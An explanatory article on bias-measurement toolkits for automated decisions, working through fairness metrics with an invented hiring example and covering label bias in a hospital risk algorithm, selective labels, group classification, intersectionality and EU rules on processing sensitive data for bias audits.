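# Bias-measurement toolkits for automated decisions: metrics, limits and embedded normative choices

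## What bias-measurement toolkits do

Bias-measurement toolkits are software packages and structured audit procedures that compare how an automated decision system treats different groups of people. An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, whom a bank lends to or which landlord a housing inspector visits. The toolkit takes a record of such decisions, splits it by a characteristic such as race, sex or age, and calculates how often each group gets a given result. The groups are usually protected groups, whose members share a characteristic covered by discrimination law or policy. A fairness metric is a number that compares decisions or errors across groups, or between similar individuals. Many toolkits also include "mitigation" algorithms, which alter a model to shrink the measured gaps. *Exploring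 How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) lists ready-made metrics and mitigation algorithms as the main things a toolkit offers.

### From data to decision

An employer that wants to automate the first screening of job applications starts with records of past applicants or staff. Each record holds some facts about a person (schooling, earlier jobs, answers to a test) and an outcome, such as whether the person did well in the job. A machine-learning program uses statistical patterns that connect the facts to the outcome to build a model. For each new applicant, the model returns a score, often between 0 and 1, that is used to rank applicants by how likely the outcome is.

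To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold, and applicants who score above it pass. In public agencies the budget often determines the threshold, as Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) explain in *Aequitas*, which presents the University of Chicago's toolkit of that name. An agency that can handle only a certain number of cases ranks everyone by score and takes that number from the top. If it hires two more inspectors, the threshold drops even though the model hasn't changed.

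A person often decides what to do with a model's output. A recruiter may call only some of the people on a shortlist, and a caseworker may overrule a recommendation. A toolkit that receives only the model's output measures its recommendations. The calculation can include people's decisions only if someone recorded them.

It also matters whether being selected helps or harms a person. Saleiro and colleagues separate assistive interventions, such as housing help for people at risk of homelessness, from punitive ones, such as an inspection that can end in a fine. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper on IBM's toolkit, defines a favourable label as the value that gives the recipient an advantage, such as getting a loan, getting a job or not being arrested. The user has to enter this value because the software cannot work it out.

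### Counting right and wrong decisions

Checking a system's decisions for errors requires a record of what the right decisions would have been. Suppose an employer knows which applicants were qualified. (This is a large assumption in real hiring, because rejected applicants never get to show what they could do.) Each applicant then has one of four outcomes. The system may select a qualified person (a true positive) or reject one (a false negative), and it may select an unqualified person (a false positive) or reject one (a true negative). Statisticians call a table of these four outcomes a confusion matrix.

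In an invented example, an employer runs a screening system on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Group A has 500 qualified applicants, and the system selects 400 of them and 100 unqualified ones. Group B has 300 qualified applicants, and the system selects 240 of them and 140 unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 |
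| Unqualified, selected | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 560 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This table yields five rates, each by a single division. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here being qualified, regardless of the system's decisions. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and it can be calculated without knowing who was qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the system selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Precision is the share of selected people who were qualified.

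| Rate | Division | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 140 ÷ 700 = 20% |
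| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ selected | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 240 ÷ 380 = 63% |

(The names vary from one package to the next. Saleiro and colleagues write "prevalence" for the base rate and "predicted prevalence" for the selection rate, and many statisticians know precision as positive predictive value. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".)

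The error rates are the same in both groups, with 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants making the shortlist. Yet 50% of Group A is shortlisted, compared with only 38% of Group B. Among shortlisted applicants, 80% of those in Group A are qualified, compared with 63% in Group B.

A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the share who are unqualified. For Group A that is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and for Group B it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Both groups have the same true and false positive rates, so the difference in base rates explains the entire gap of 12 percentage points in selection rates, as well as the gap in precision.

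A lawyer for the Group B applicants would quote 38% against 50%, while the company that sold the system would quote 80% for both groups. Both calculations are correct, but they don't settle whether the system is fair to Group B. That depends partly on why only 300 people in Group B count as qualified and who decided that.

### Where the toolkits came from

People made these comparisons long before there was software for them. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose Title VII barred employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The public immediately began to ask whether the tests used by employers and universities discriminated in this way. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high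 or too low for members of a subgroup. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little sign of such bias. Writing about employment in 1966, Robert Guion defined unfairness as people with equal chances of succeeding in a job having unequal chances of being hired. He also recognised that nobody can observe a person's chance of success, since an employer sees only whether the person succeeds or fails after being hired.

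By the early 1970s the argument had moved from the test itself to how people used it. Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number qualified, should be the same for every group. In 1973 Nancy Cole called for equal true positive rates, and Linn set out, without endorsing it, a criterion of equal precision. The invented employer's system satisfies Cole's criterion and fails Linn's. Thorndike's criterion gives the oddest result of the three. The ratio is 1.0 for Group A (500 selected, 500 qualified) and about 1.27 for Group B (380 selected, 300 qualified), so by this measure the system favours Group B over Group A.

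In March 1976 the field's main journal gave a whole issue to the subject. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the work then largely stopped. Researchers had produced several conflicting criteria and had no agreed way to choose among them. Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models" and that people needed to deal with them explicitly. In 2001, Cole judged that some thirty years of research had yielded no analysis that could unequivocally show a test to be fair or unfair. This history is discouraging because today's toolkits compute several of the same quantities.

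The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* gave US employers a rule of thumb that requires only selection rates. Under this four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In the invented case, 38% divided by 50% is 0.76, just below the 0.8 threshold. Saleiro and colleagues use the same threshold as an example of how a toolkit user might set the range of disparities they will accept as fair. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact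 Guidance*.

Computer scientists took up the subject again from about 2011. Interest grew sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, disagreed publicly over whether the score was biased. Each side relied on a different metric. The number of definitions also grew, and Bellamy and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 in the research literature by 2018.

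The first programs were mostly research code, including FairML in 2016 and FairTest and Themis in 2017. Saleiro and colleagues described most of the tools then available as ad hoc analyses and implementations of published definitions. Larger institutions followed in 2018. In May, the University of Chicago released Aequitas and Microsoft started the project that became Fairlearn. On 11 September, Wexler (2018), in *The What-If Tool*, announced Google's tool for probing models without writing code. IBM released AI Fairness 360 that autumn, with more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. According to *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), that project has been governed independently of Microsoft since 2021.

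Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, examined 62 open-source fairness repositories and found that only 20 were actively maintained. Anyone who plans to repeat a measurement next year with the same code should first check whether the project is still maintained.

### Libraries, dashboards, checklists and audits

Most of the well-known toolkits are Python libraries whose functions an analyst calls from a program. The simplest use of Fairlearn needs a metric and three columns of data: what the model predicted for each person, what the true outcome was, and which group the person belongs to. Some libraries now do more than measure bias. Aequitas began as a tool for auditing alone. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added tools for training, tuning and comparing models, with 15 methods built in, partly because users of AI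 Fairness 360 and Fairlearn had to find other packages for jobs such as tuning. This is convenient for developers, but a team may end up checking its model with the same metric it trained the model to satisfy.

Dashboards present similar calculations through charts and buttons. In Google's What-If Tool, a user can edit one person's details, run the model again and see how the prediction changes, or split the data by several characteristics at once. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) write in *The What-If Tool* that they had hoped data journalists, activists and civil society groups would use it, but trials with users changed their minds. The tool requires a trained model and a dataset, and the people who had both were users such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers. Programming was therefore only part of the obstacle for outsiders. Aequitas requires somewhat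 less, since a user can upload a table of decisions and outcomes to its web page without having the model, but a rejected applicant does not have that table either.

Mim classes checklists as guidance tools, as opposed to analysis tools such as Aequitas, and gives the example of Deon, a small program that adds an ethics checklist to a software project. A checklist computes no metrics, but it can make a team consider matters that the data does not contain, such as whether the decision should be automated at all.

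In an outside audit, somebody other than the developer examines the system. Saleiro and colleagues want data scientists to audit internally while choosing between models, and the policymaker or client to audit before accepting the system and again at intervals, in case it has become less fair. An outside auditor may well run the same library as the developer and get the same figures, but the two audits differ in who chose the metric and the data, and in who can refuse the system if the figures look bad.

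Toolkit developers describe their output in different ways. Bellamy and colleagues at IBM define a fairness metric as "a quantification of unwanted bias in training data or models". Weerts and colleagues are more guarded. They hold that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and they treat assessment as a way to find out which groups a system may be harming disproportionately, and how. The findings may sometimes lead a team to argue against using the system at all. On that view, the 12-point gap between Group A and Group B is a reason to investigate what is happening to Group B's applicants. If IBM's definition is read literally, the same table shows 12 points of unwanted bias when the analyst picks the selection rate, and none when the analyst picks the true positive rate. Employers, regulators and rejected applicants therefore all need to know what they can justifiably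 conclude from such a number.

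## Defining the decision, the outcome and the groups

A toolkit's user must first specify which decision to count, which outcome to treat as correct, and which group each person belongs to. In the invented hiring example, these inputs are "selected", "qualified", and A or B. The software accepts any definitions it is given, so a poor choice can shrink, widen or hide the measured gap between groups. Choosing a different metric later will not correct this.

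### Which decision

Applicants want jobs, but a screening system only produces a shortlist. Suppose interviewers hire 100 of the 500 people shortlisted from Group A and 57 of the 380 from Group B. The impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule tests, was 0.76 for the screening system and is 15% ÷ 20%, or 0.75, for the interviews. Over the whole process, 10% of Group A's applicants and 5.7% of Group B's get jobs, a ratio of 0.57. The ratios multiply, so two stages at 0.85 each would pass the four-fifths rule separately but fail it together, with a combined ratio of 0.72.

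A later stage can also cancel an earlier gap, so an audit of final outcomes alone can miss it. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, a state agency used a written test as the first step towards promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, and argued that this final result answered the discrimination complaint. The court rejected that argument 5 to 4, ruling that the people who had failed the test could still challenge it.

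Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that a model's metrics also don't capture what happened before the model ran, such as data selection and cleaning. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits covering the stages before and after the model, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

The user also has to decide which errors cause the harm. When the system selects people for help, the people wronged are mostly those it misses, and when it selects people for a penalty, they are mostly those it selects wrongly. A court might use the same prediction of reoffending to keep a defendant in jail or to offer drug treatment, and an analyst who uses the same metric for both will count the wrong errors for one of them.

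### Which outcome

An employer can observe a person's address, but can only infer whether that person is "qualified" from other things it observes. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls an idea that must be inferred in this way a construct. Socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness are other examples. Operationalising a construct means choosing what to observe and a rule for turning those observations into a number. An employer might operationalise "qualified" as a supervisor's rating of at least four out of five after a year in the job.

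Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting numbers capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, to be supported with evidence and argument, and divide it into seven aspects. The right-hand column applies each aspect to the supervisor's rating.

| Aspect | What it asks | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | Do obviously excellent staff get high ratings? |
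| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Does the rating reflect work that the supervisor never sees? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that people have already validated? | Do ratings match the results of work samples? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | Do ratings rise when staff share the supervisor's background? |
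| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Do highly rated staff attract fewer complaints? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Do ratings rise after training that improves the work? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Do staff neglect everything that the rating omits? |

They also ask for reliability, which means that similar inputs should give similar results. A model that infers teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores gave a respected New York City teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's pay over a rolling month, so it could treat two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as an income of £2,000 a month. Any fairness metric that relied on the teacher's score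 or the claimant's income figure would include the same error.

The COMPAS reoffending score has a validity problem of the same kind. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Police arrest some innocent people and never catch many guilty ones, and if they watch one group more closely, that group will have more arrests for the same behaviour. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a rival score also based on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, so comparing the two would give false reassurance instead of revealing the problem.

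Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome (the "label" that a machine-learning model learns to predict) misrepresents the thing one cares about, and does so unequally across groups. Suppose that whoever assessed the applicants in the invented example underrated Group B, and that 100 of its 560 "unqualified, rejected" people could do the job. Group B would then have 400 qualified applicants, of whom the system selected 240, so its true positive rate would be 60%. The toolkit would still report 80%, the same as for Group A.

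### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of label bias comes from American hospitals, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such algorithms to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one algorithm's scores, inputs and objective, along with the patients' later records. Outside researchers rarely get all of these. Healthcare Finance News identified the algorithm's maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

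The sample covered insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It included 6,079 people who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white with no other race or ethnicity. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for consideration for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

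Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, which here means that patients with the same score should turn out equally ill on average, whatever their race. They found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory measures showed the same pattern. When the researchers repeated the test with costs in place of illness, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The algorithm would therefore have passed a check against cost, the outcome it was built to predict.

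The explanation is that equally ill patients receive different amounts of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and children, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' own attitudes. Whatever the reasons, even an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are.

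To find out how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and looked at the patients each one placed in roughly the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
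| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost raised the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so someone has to decide which group the programme is meant to serve. A larger change often quoted from the same paper, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers kept replacing healthier white patients just above the original algorithm's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill.

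Optum, which made the model, repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern, with Black patients carrying 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In its public response, Optum stressed that the study had found its model "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but the bias arose because the model predicted cost rather than health.

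A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so patients who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are on the new label too. If that affects Black patients more, the real gap was larger than the one in the study. The programme also rests on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from it, which none of these models tests.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

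The hospital had records of costs and diagnoses for every patient, whether or not they joined the programme. An employer, by contrast, learns how well people do a job only by hiring them. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

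Suppose the invented employer doesn't know whether the people it rejected were qualified. It can still calculate selection rates and precision, but not the true positive rate, which depends on how many qualified people it turned away. Anywhere from none to all of Group B's 620 rejected applicants could have been qualified, so the group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 28% (240 ÷ 860) to 100%. For Group A, the range is 44% (400 ÷ 900) to 100%.

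If the analyst loads only people with known outcomes, a toolkit can miss a gap in true positive rates between groups. Suppose the employer tests a replacement model on the 880 people whom the old system selected. The new model picks 320 of the 400 qualified people from Group A and 192 of the 240 from Group B, which is 80% in both cases. But the old system also rejected 100 qualified people from Group A and 60 from Group B. If the new model would pick 60 of those rejected from Group A but only 6 from Group B, its true positive rates across all qualified people are 76% (380 ÷ 500) and 66% (198 ÷ 300). The test misses this ten-point gap because its data leave out everyone the old system rejected.

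The most direct remedy is to select a few people at random regardless of their score and see how they do. A housing department can do this fairly cheaply by inspecting some randomly chosen buildings, but an employer would have to hire people it expects to fail. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences in leniency between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict one would hold, so researchers can see what those defendants do. This works only if judges receive cases more or less at random, and it provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge would keep in jail.

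### Who belongs to which group

Real groups have less clear boundaries than Group A and Group B, and they depend on how people design the form and code the answers. In the hospital study, patients reported their own race, which is the usual standard, and the researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever else they had selected. The researchers acknowledged that this kept them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

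Software can simplify groups further by default. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents a package that prepares 44 datasets for fairness research. When the user wants two-category data, which many bias-reducing algorithms require, the package sorts people into a majority and a minority unless told otherwise. If the minority combines two equally large groups with selection rates of 55% and 25%, the merged rate is 40%, which describes neither group. Simson and colleagues stress that users can change these defaults and that they are not meant to be universally correct.

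Many people leave the demographic question blank, which is a recurring problem in New York's hiring audits, and those who do may differ systematically from those who answer. Suppose 300 of Group B's 1,000 applicants decline to answer, and the system selected only 60 of those 300. If an analyst drops them, Group B's selection rate rises from 38% to 46% (320 of 700), and its impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.91.

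When data on people's group membership are missing, analysts sometimes infer them. US lenders, for example, are barred from asking most credit applicants about their race, so the federal consumer finance regulator has estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. BISG starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each group. It multiplies each share by the fraction of that group's members who live in the applicant's neighbourhood, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

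Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to Group A and 40% to Group B, and that 1% of all Group A members and 4% of all Group B members live in a certain neighbourhood. For a person with that surname who lives there, multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.006 for Group A and 0.016 for Group B. The probability that the person belongs to Group B is therefore 0.016 ÷ 0.022, or about 73%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. An analyst who assigns everyone to their most likely group will put all such people in Group B and misclassify about 27% of them.

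The effect of those errors depends on which people are misclassified. In the table below, the analyst puts 200 people from each group into the other. In the middle row, these people are selected at the same rate as their real group. In the last row, the misclassified members of Group B live in richer, mainly Group A areas and are selected at a rate of 60%, while the misclassified members of Group A live in poorer areas and are selected at a rate of 30%.

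| Group labels | "Group A" selected | "Group B" selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 12.0 points | 0.76 |
| 20% wrong, unrelated to selection | 476 of 1,000 | 404 of 1,000 | 7.2 points | 0.85 |
| 20% wrong, related to neighbourhood | 560 of 1,000 | 320 of 1,000 | 24.0 points | 0.57 |

The same error rate can therefore lift the employer above the four-fifths threshold or double the apparent gap. Using the probabilities as weights, instead of a single best guess, avoids the hard cut-off but does not fix the problem in the last row, where neighbourhood affects both the guess and the person's chances.

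### People who belong to two groups at once

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, drew on a 1976 case in which a US court refused to let Black women at General Motors combine claims of race and sex discrimination. The company could point to the women and Black workers it had hired, although the women were white and the Black workers were men.

The same thing can happen in a toolkit. The invented system selects 80% of qualified applicants in Group A and 80% in Group B. Here are the same 800 qualified applicants, also divided by sex.

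| Qualified applicants selected | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 215 of 250 (86%) | 185 of 250 (74%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Group B | 105 of 150 (70%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Both | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |

A qualified woman in Group B has a 70% chance of selection, compared with 90% for a qualified man in the same group, even though checks by group alone and by sex alone show no gap.

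Checking every combination of attributes quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, seven ethnic categories and four age bands make 56 groups, many of them too small to give stable figures. Splitting groups can also exclude people from an audit, because New York's hiring law lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino quote, people of two or more races make up 3.4% of the city's population, but women of two or more races make up 1.83% and men 1.57%. If an employer's applicants mirrored the city, its auditor could leave out both groups.

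### Legal permission to hold the data

The hospital algorithm did not use race, and the researchers found the disparity only because the hospital had recorded race separately. An organisation that wants to check for bias therefore has a reason to collect the information that privacy law discourages it from collecting. Bias checks and privacy law are both meant to protect the same people, since a file of employees' religion or ethnicity can leak or help somebody to discriminate.

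In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so European employers can check for gaps by sex or age far more easily. Guessing ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic. Explicit consent is one exception, though a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

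Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) studied this provision. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concluded that the Act had largely met the concern that the GDPR needed a new exemption. That was true for providers, but the Act gave no such permission to "deployers", such as an employer that bought a high-risk system.

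*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this in July 2026 by replacing Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict reuse and access, document why the processing was necessary, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January for any extension to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the strict-necessity test.

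Read literally, two of these conditions make auditing harder. The ban on access by other parties makes it hard to give an outside auditor the raw records, and the duty to delete makes it hard to repeat a measurement on the same people the next year. The permission also takes effect well before 2 December 2027, when providers of high-risk hiring systems must start meeting the Act's own requirement to examine their data for bias. Article 4a expressly puts no duty on deployers to look for bias. Separate amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its position in October 2026, while Parliament had yet to settle its own.

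### Judging a model apart from its setting

Some critics think that even careful definitions of the decision, the outcome and the groups do not resolve the main difficulty. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness belongs to a whole arrangement of people, institutions and software. Computer scientists usually isolate one component, define its inputs and outputs, and ignore the rest. Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for analyses that leave out people whose actions determine the result, such as a judge who follows a risk score for some defendants and overrides it for others. They also warn of a "portability trap", in which a model that suited one setting is used in another where its assumptions fail. On this view, the invented screening system is not the kind of thing that can be fair or unfair.

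They advise drawing the line more widely, so that it includes the people involved, rather than giving up on measurement. The hospital study shows that this is possible. Obermeyer and colleagues looked at whom the doctors eventually enrolled, and 19.2% of those patients were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The researchers concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83).

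In that case the wider measurement supported the narrow one. The main fault was in the label, and researchers could find and largely repair it by examining the model alone. Testing a component can support a claim about that component, which is often what an engineer needs. Such a test is not enough to justify telling applicants that the hiring process treats them fairly, because that also depends on interviews, offers and overrides.

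## Choosing a group metric and knowing what it assumes

Once the user has defined the decision, the outcome and the groups, a toolkit can compute dozens of comparisons, and someone has to decide which ones matter. In 2018, Saleiro and colleagues found no consensus on which to use. The six group metrics below are the most common. Each requires some probability to be equal across groups, and they differ mainly in which people they compare.

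| Metric | Must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(selected given group) | 50% | 38% |
| Conditional demographic parity | P(selected given group and a legitimate factor) | 70% with a certificate, 20% without | 70% with a certificate, 20% without |
| Equal opportunity | P(selected given group and qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | P(selected given group and qualified), and P(selected given group and unqualified) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
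| Predictive parity | P(qualified given group and selected) | 80% | 63% |
| Calibration | P(qualified given group and score), at every score | Matches the score | Matches the score |

P(selected given group and qualified) is the share of a group's qualified people whom the system selects. The certificate and the scores, explained below, are new details about the invented employer.

### Equal selection rates

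Demographic parity fits the complaint that people from one group rarely get in, which Group B's applicants could make here. An analyst can use this metric even when the record of who was qualified is missing or wrong. Its moral assumption is that the groups have an equal claim to whatever the system gives out. That is plausible for an online job advertisement, since women have as good a claim as men to know about the vacancy.

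Equal selection rates can still hide careless treatment. Suppose the employer keeps its screening of Group A, which selects 500 people, but picks 500 people from Group B by lottery. Both selection rates are now 50%. But the lottery finds only about 150 of Group B's 300 qualified applicants, while the screening finds 400 of Group A's 500 qualified applicants. The lottery also sends about 350 unqualified people to interviews that they will probably fail.

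Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike on a factor that counts as a good reason for treating applicants differently. Suppose 600 applicants in Group A and 360 in Group B hold a trade certificate, and the system selects 70% of holders and 20% of everyone else. That makes 420 + 80 = 500 people from Group A and 252 + 128 = 380 from Group B, the same totals as before. Certificate holders are selected at the same rate in both groups, and so are non-holders, so the whole 12-point gap comes from Group A having more certificate holders.

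Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the classic case for this comparison. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Most of the gap disappeared when statisticians compared men and women within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

The metric assumes that the factor is legitimate and that both groups had a fair chance to acquire it. If the hypothetical employer runs the only apprenticeship that leads to the certificate, and has mostly offered it to Group A, the metric shows no gap even though the employer created the difference. An analyst can make most gaps disappear by continuing to add conditions.

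### Equal rates among people with the same outcome

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. The criterion is Nancy Cole's, and computer scientists gave it this name in 2016. It fits the complaint that qualified people from one group are turned away more often than those from another. Nobody in the invented case can make that complaint, because the true positive rate is 80% for both groups. Using this metric means assuming that qualified people are the ones with a claim and that the records identify them correctly.

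Equal true positive rates are a suitable goal when a benefit cannot reach everyone who needs it, as with the food subsidy in *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Aequitas team members Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani. If the rates are equal, a needy family has the same chance of help whichever group it belongs to. Comparing the rates of missed families would be much less informative. If the agency reaches 1% of needy families in one group and 2% in another, it misses 99% and 98%, which look almost identical even though families in the second group are twice as likely to get help.

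Equal opportunity does not limit favouritism towards unqualified applicants. The invented employer could accept 250 of Group A's 500 unqualified applicants because they know somebody at the firm, while rejecting 560 of Group B's 700, and the true positive rates would both stay at 80%.

(The name can also mislead. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe equal opportunity as equal *false* positive rates. In their examples the "positive" decision is to detain a defendant or refuse a loan, so a false positive is a person who deserved better. Anyone comparing two audits should check which decision each one counts as positive.)

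Equalised odds would expose the favours, because it also requires equal false positive rates. It fits the complaint that the system makes a given kind of mistake more often about one group. It suits a passport gate that matches faces to photographs, because border staff can establish who the traveller is and both kinds of mistake do harm.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how the false positive rate can improve while people are treated worse. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would commit no violent crime if released, and a court detains 300 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. Prosecutors then start charging people, most of them Black, with minor drug offences. This brings in 500 more Black defendants who pose no risk of violence, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 300 ÷ 1,500, or 20%, and the true positive rate doesn't change. If white defendants already had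 the same two rates, the system now satisfies equalised odds because prosecutors charged 500 more Black people.

### Equal meaning for the same prediction

Predictive parity compares how often decisions to select someone were right in each group. In the invented case, precision is lower for Group B, so interviewers may learn to expect less of its candidates. Unequal precision is more serious when selection is a punishment. Rodolfa and colleagues give the example of prisoners who can see that inmates from one group are wrongly in jail more often than inmates from another.

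Their chapter also contains the clearest example of the metric failing. In Group A, a court jails 100 of 1,000 people, including 10 who are innocent. The 900 who go free are all guilty. In Group B, the court jails 300 of 3,000 people, including 30 who are innocent. The 2,700 who go free are all innocent. Precision is 90% in both groups, yet the court has jailed every innocent person in Group A (10 of 10) and 1.1% of those in Group B (30 of 2,730).

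Calibration applies to scores rather than decisions. Suppose the employer's system gave these scores and selected everyone above 0.35.

| Score | Group A applicants | Qualified | Group B applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 220 | 176 (80%) |
| 0.40 | 0 | – | 160 | 64 (40%) |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 (20%) | 220 | 44 (20%) |
| 0.04 | 0 | – | 400 | 16 (4%) |

Each score means the same thing in both groups, so the scores are calibrated. Precision still differs because Group B's shortlist includes 160 people with a score of 0.40 and Group A's includes none.

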